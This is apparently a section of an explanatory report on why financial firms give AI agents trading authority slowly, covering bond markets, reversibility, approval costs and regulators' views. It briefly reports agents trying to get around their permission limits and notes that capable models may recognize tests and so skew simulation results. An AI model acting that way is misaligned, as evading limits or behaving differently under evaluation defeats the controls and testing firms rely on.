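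Automated execution has spread more slowly in corporate bonds than in shares. A large company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, many of which don't trade on a typical day. An algorithm that splits an order into smaller trades needs a steady flow of prices and trades, which most bonds don't have. Investors more often request quotes electronically from several dealers and pick the best one. Some desks automate that choice for small orders, for instance by accepting the best of five quotes if it is within 10 cents of a reference price.

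| Market | Approximate level | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU markets overall | Professional trading without algorithms is the exception | Any algorithm that determines part of an order |
| Spot currencies | 10 to 20 percent of turnover in 2020 | Execution algorithms only |
| US investment-grade corporate bonds | About half of trading in the mid-2020s | All electronic trading, mostly requests for quotes |
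| US high-yield corporate bonds | About a third of trading in the mid-2020s | The same |

The first row is ESMA's judgment, and the second comes from the Bank for International Settlements' 2020 report on currency markets. The rows measure different things, so the table is a better guide to the order in which markets automated than to the size of the gaps between them. Electronic trading includes trades in which a person chooses every quote, so the share of bond trading that software executes without a person is lower than the table's figures.

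Tim Whipman of the trading technology company TransFICC describes the same sequence in GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate*. He says bond markets spent a decade or two moving onto electronic systems, and automation is the next phase. His company sells the automation, but the history of stocks and currencies supports his point. Execution is still more manual for roughly 30 to 40 percent of trading volume at a typical fund manager that invests heavily in stocks, according to BCG's *Rebuilding Asset Management for an AI First World*.

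Infrequent trading also makes it harder to find out whether an algorithm helps. If costs vary by 50 basis points from order to order, a trial needs 784 orders to detect a saving of 10 basis points reliably. The provider of stock algorithms that Beason and Wahal studied handled about that many parent orders in half a day. A desk that places 500 comparable bond orders a year would need more than 18 months.

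### What separates fast from slow

The table below compares five uses of software on the factors that people most often suggest.

| | Coding agents at firms | Algorithms for large stocks | Algorithms for corporate bonds | Language models trading for firms | Language models trading for private customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Among the most common agents | Normal | Partial | At most 9% expect it | Over 150,000 accounts at Robinhood |
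| Time to measure the benefit | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Often over a year | Years, if the agent picks the investments | Years |
| Can the owner undo a mistake? | Usually, before release | No | No | No | No |
| Can people explain its choices? | Only partly | Mostly | Mostly | Only partly | Only partly |
| Depends on an outside AI company? | Usually | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| Who bears a loss? | The firm | The firm or its client | The firm or its client | The firm or its client | The customer |

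Firms usually mention data security first, and it was the biggest constraint in every group that Barclays surveyed. In the British survey, 40 percent of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using outside AI, and 34 percent named limited transparency. More than half the institutions in the Hong Kong Academy's study considered explainability and operational risk the main challenges with agents. In S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, investors also mention strict internal approvals and bans on public AI tools.

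A coding agent raises nearly all the same concerns. It may read confidential code, it usually runs on another company's model, and nobody can fully explain its output. Yet DIGIT reports that coding and office productivity agents are the most widely deployed kinds. These concerns probably slow AI adoption in general, but they don't explain why firms give the same models authority over code long before authority over trades.

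Dependence on vendors doesn't explain the pace of adoption. According to 凤凰网, British firms already rely on outside suppliers for most of their important AI systems, even though only 24 percent say they understand those systems in depth.

How easily people can undo a mistake explains more about the pace of adoption. Programmers can test code written by an agent and discard it before customers use it. A firm can reverse a trade only by trading in the opposite direction, at whatever price the market then offers. Messages to customers fall in between, since a firm can't unsend one but can usually correct it cheaply. Their adoption is also in between, with 16 percent of British firms using agents for automated customer communications and 34 percent either doing so or planning to.

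But irreversibility can't be a complete explanation, because execution algorithms make irreversible trades all day. Their owners accept this because the mandate is narrow, the limits are well tested and the savings show up within weeks. A language model that picks stocks has none of those advantages. In liquid markets, a language model that only executes orders would have to beat an existing algorithm that is cheap, fast and predictable, which is much harder than beating a person with a telephone, as the first algorithms did.

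Firms could make any loss as small as they like by giving the agent a tiny mandate. The trouble is that the gain becomes tiny as well, while much of the cost of approval stays the same. Suppose testing, legal review and monitoring cost a firm $500,000 in the first year, and the agent saves 2 basis points. The firm needs to trade $2.5 billion through it to break even:

$500,000 / 0.0002 = $2.5 billion

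A firm that lets the agent trade only $50 million a year saves $10,000. This would help explain why large firms are ahead, and why a small pilot, even a perfectly safe one, can be hard to justify unless the firm expects to expand it.

Private customers pay almost nothing to connect an agent, need no approval from a risk department, and bear the losses themselves. Robinhood's customers opened the accounts in the table within about four months, without good evidence that the agents made money. These customers use much the same models as the banks, so the difference in the speed of adoption must come mostly from who has to approve the agent, who pays for its mistakes and how much money is involved. Most of the accounts are small, so many customers may have opened them out of curiosity.

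Firms therefore don't need a measurable benefit to adopt AI. The European fund companies are another example. Of these, 91 percent expect to spend more on AI over the next three years, but only 21.5 percent have a formal way to measure the return. Measurable benefit seems to matter more when a firm decides whether to give an agent authority. A manager can buy an AI research assistant without figures to justify it, but a risk committee will want figures before it lets software trade a client's money.

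Competition also affects how much firms use AI more than how much authority they give it. Barclays found that 72 percent of hedge funds used AI daily, compared with 49 percent of traditional fund managers, and attributed the gap to the hedge funds' faster strategies. The gap was much smaller in trading and execution, where at most 23 percent of hedge funds and at most 16 percent of traditional managers gave AI more than a limited role.

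Publicized failures have had less effect on the use of trading algorithms than one might expect. Beason and Wahal's sample of orders from 2012 to 2016 shows that firms kept using algorithms after Knight Capital's accident in 2012. An accident involving an AI agent might have a larger effect, because firms do not yet depend on AI agents for trading.

It is hard to isolate any one cause from these comparisons, because corporate bonds differ from stocks in many ways at once, as do private customers from banks. The stock exchange's staged change in 2003 is the only case here in which who got the new technology first was close to random. The evidence is therefore strongest for electronic trading, fairly good for quick feedback and for who bears the loss, and weak for explainability and dependence on vendors as separate causes.

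### Is the caution well placed?

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on what was holding firms back from adopting AI: one for smaller and British-focused banks, one for the largest global banks and one for insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms' second-line risk functions, which check the work of the business side, were cautious about AI and that this may delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether that much caution was optimal or unavoidable.

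Participants gave two possible reasons for the pace of adoption. Risk departments lack people with AI skills, and they want to show supervisors that they have fully complied. Conventional validators try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Several participants thought this approach would be unsustainable as generative AI and agents multiply, and preferred to put more effort into testing systems, monitoring them and setting limits on outcomes.

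Participants also described contractual and legal delays. AI suppliers often don't know what regulated firms need in a contract, so negotiations drag on. Data protection law sometimes requires a formal impact assessment before a firm can deploy a system, and international firms have to satisfy several countries' rules.

Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and they praised the Prudential Regulation Authority's existing approach. The Bank, which includes the Authority, hosted the event, and observers from the FCA and the Treasury attended, so some participants may have held back criticism. Still, regulators don't generally require a person to approve every output or action. The SFC, for example, wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and potential impact.

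Delays of this kind are common outside finance too. In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives in 20 industries, 75 percent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the delays prevented accidents or just wasted time.

A rough calculation helps. If an execution agent would save 2 basis points on $10 billion of trading a year, waiting a year costs the firm $2 million. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a loss as large as Knight's by more than about 0.4 percentage points:

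$2 million / $460 million = 0.43 percent

That is a small reduction, and a cautious risk manager could easily believe that another year of testing would achieve it. But if a hard cap in the order gateway limits the worst loss to $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that loss by 40 percentage points, which few delays could do. A firm with good limits can therefore justify moving much faster than one without them, and a risk department will usually achieve more by improving the limits than by postponing the decision.

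By contrast, a firm that delays adopting an agent that picks investments gives up little assured gain, because nobody has shown that such agents reliably earn more than the market.

A firm's own calculation also leaves out the harm to others if many agents sell together. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that firms weren't yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system. By November the committee was examining how firms' use of agents might become a threat, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Regulators therefore have a reason to be more cautious than any single firm would be.

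People who run trading businesses disagree. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính* reports that Ron Minsky, who helps lead technology at the trading firm Jane Street, described a serious security problem with AI agents that try to get around the limits on their permissions. This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the agent, but a weaker reason to avoid agents altogether. *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026) reports that bond traders on a panel in Boston said their duty to clients must remain the governing constraint. But that duty could favor automation if an algorithm gets clients a better price.

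Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the fund manager Invesco, goes further and argues in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that automation has already "gone too far" at investment firms. He complains that managers have used it to make traders handle more volume with fewer colleagues, which has left desks especially short of junior staff. His objection is to how firms spend the savings, and it has some force even if every algorithm works well, because of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

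Executives at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management business see hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading as ready for agents. *AI could shrink trader roles* raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager. Hedging is the most plausible of the three tasks because the firm knows what exposure it wants to remove, can check within minutes whether the agent has removed it, and can block any order that would increase it. Bond trading is harder for the same reasons that slowed the adoption of conventional algorithms.

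The UK government wants finance to adopt AI faster, and the examples in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* include fraud detection, personalized customer support and agents that make payments. A firm could adopt most of these uses without connecting a language model to its order gateway.

### Would better models be enough?

Models are improving quickly, and Breeden told central bankers in June that the improvement was accelerating. But she treated capability as only one of four influences on the transition to AI, along with whether computing power keeps up with demand, where adoption takes hold, and how investors finance it. GFTN's *Moving from Hype to Impact* (2026) concludes from practitioners' discussion at another industry roundtable that the technology has caught up but institutions largely have not, and it names firms' data as the bottleneck.

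The British surveys give some support to this view. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind modern AI, made up 17 percent of AI uses, and that only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In 2026, generative AI made up 56 percent of reported AI systems, and 2 percent of firms had broadly autonomous agents. The two autonomy figures don't measure a trend, because one counts uses and the other counts firms, but firms clearly haven't rushed to give up control as models have become much better.

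Better models could still speed up adoption, partly by shortening the time needed to prove a strategy's skill. Doubling the strategy's Sharpe ratio cuts that time by three quarters.

| True Sharpe ratio | Time to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 months |

If a future agent performed as well as the one in the last row, firms would need little persuading to use it. But a ratio of 4 is extremely rare in strategies that can absorb a lot of money, and profits tend to shrink as competitors get equally good agents.

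Better models might also automate work that conventional algorithms couldn't, because those algorithms needed electronic prices in a standard format. A language model can read a dealer's chat message, compare the offer with a client's written mandate and draft a reply. BCG expects AI to help with requests for quotes, negotiation and mandate interpretation in less electronic markets. Bond desks might then automate some of their manual work without waiting for the whole market to trade electronically. They would still have few trades to compare the agent's prices against.

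Approval could also become cheaper. If AI tools wrote and ran most of the tests, and the cost of approving an agent fell from $500,000 to $100,000, the trading volume at which the firm in the earlier example breaks even would fall from $2.5 billion to $500 million, which many more firms reach. This would also ease the shortage of skilled staff that the Bank's participants described, if the risk department could trust the tools.

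Greater capability does much less to speed up proof that an agent won't fail disastrously. That proof still takes years of live trading, and each new model has to start a new record, so faster progress can leave firms with a shorter one. Simulations can replace some of the missing record, but more capable models are often better at recognizing a test, which can make the results less reliable. Firms can also accept that the agent may fail and limit how much money it can lose, as they already do with ordinary algorithms.

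For these reasons, firms will probably give language models authority first over small, frequent and easily measured trades, such as routine hedges, and much later over the choice of investments. A clear success at one large firm could speed this up considerably, because its competitors would then have evidence of the benefit. In the SFC's survey, 95 percent of institutions expected to deploy AI faster over the following 12 months, and some were using agents for trading-related work.
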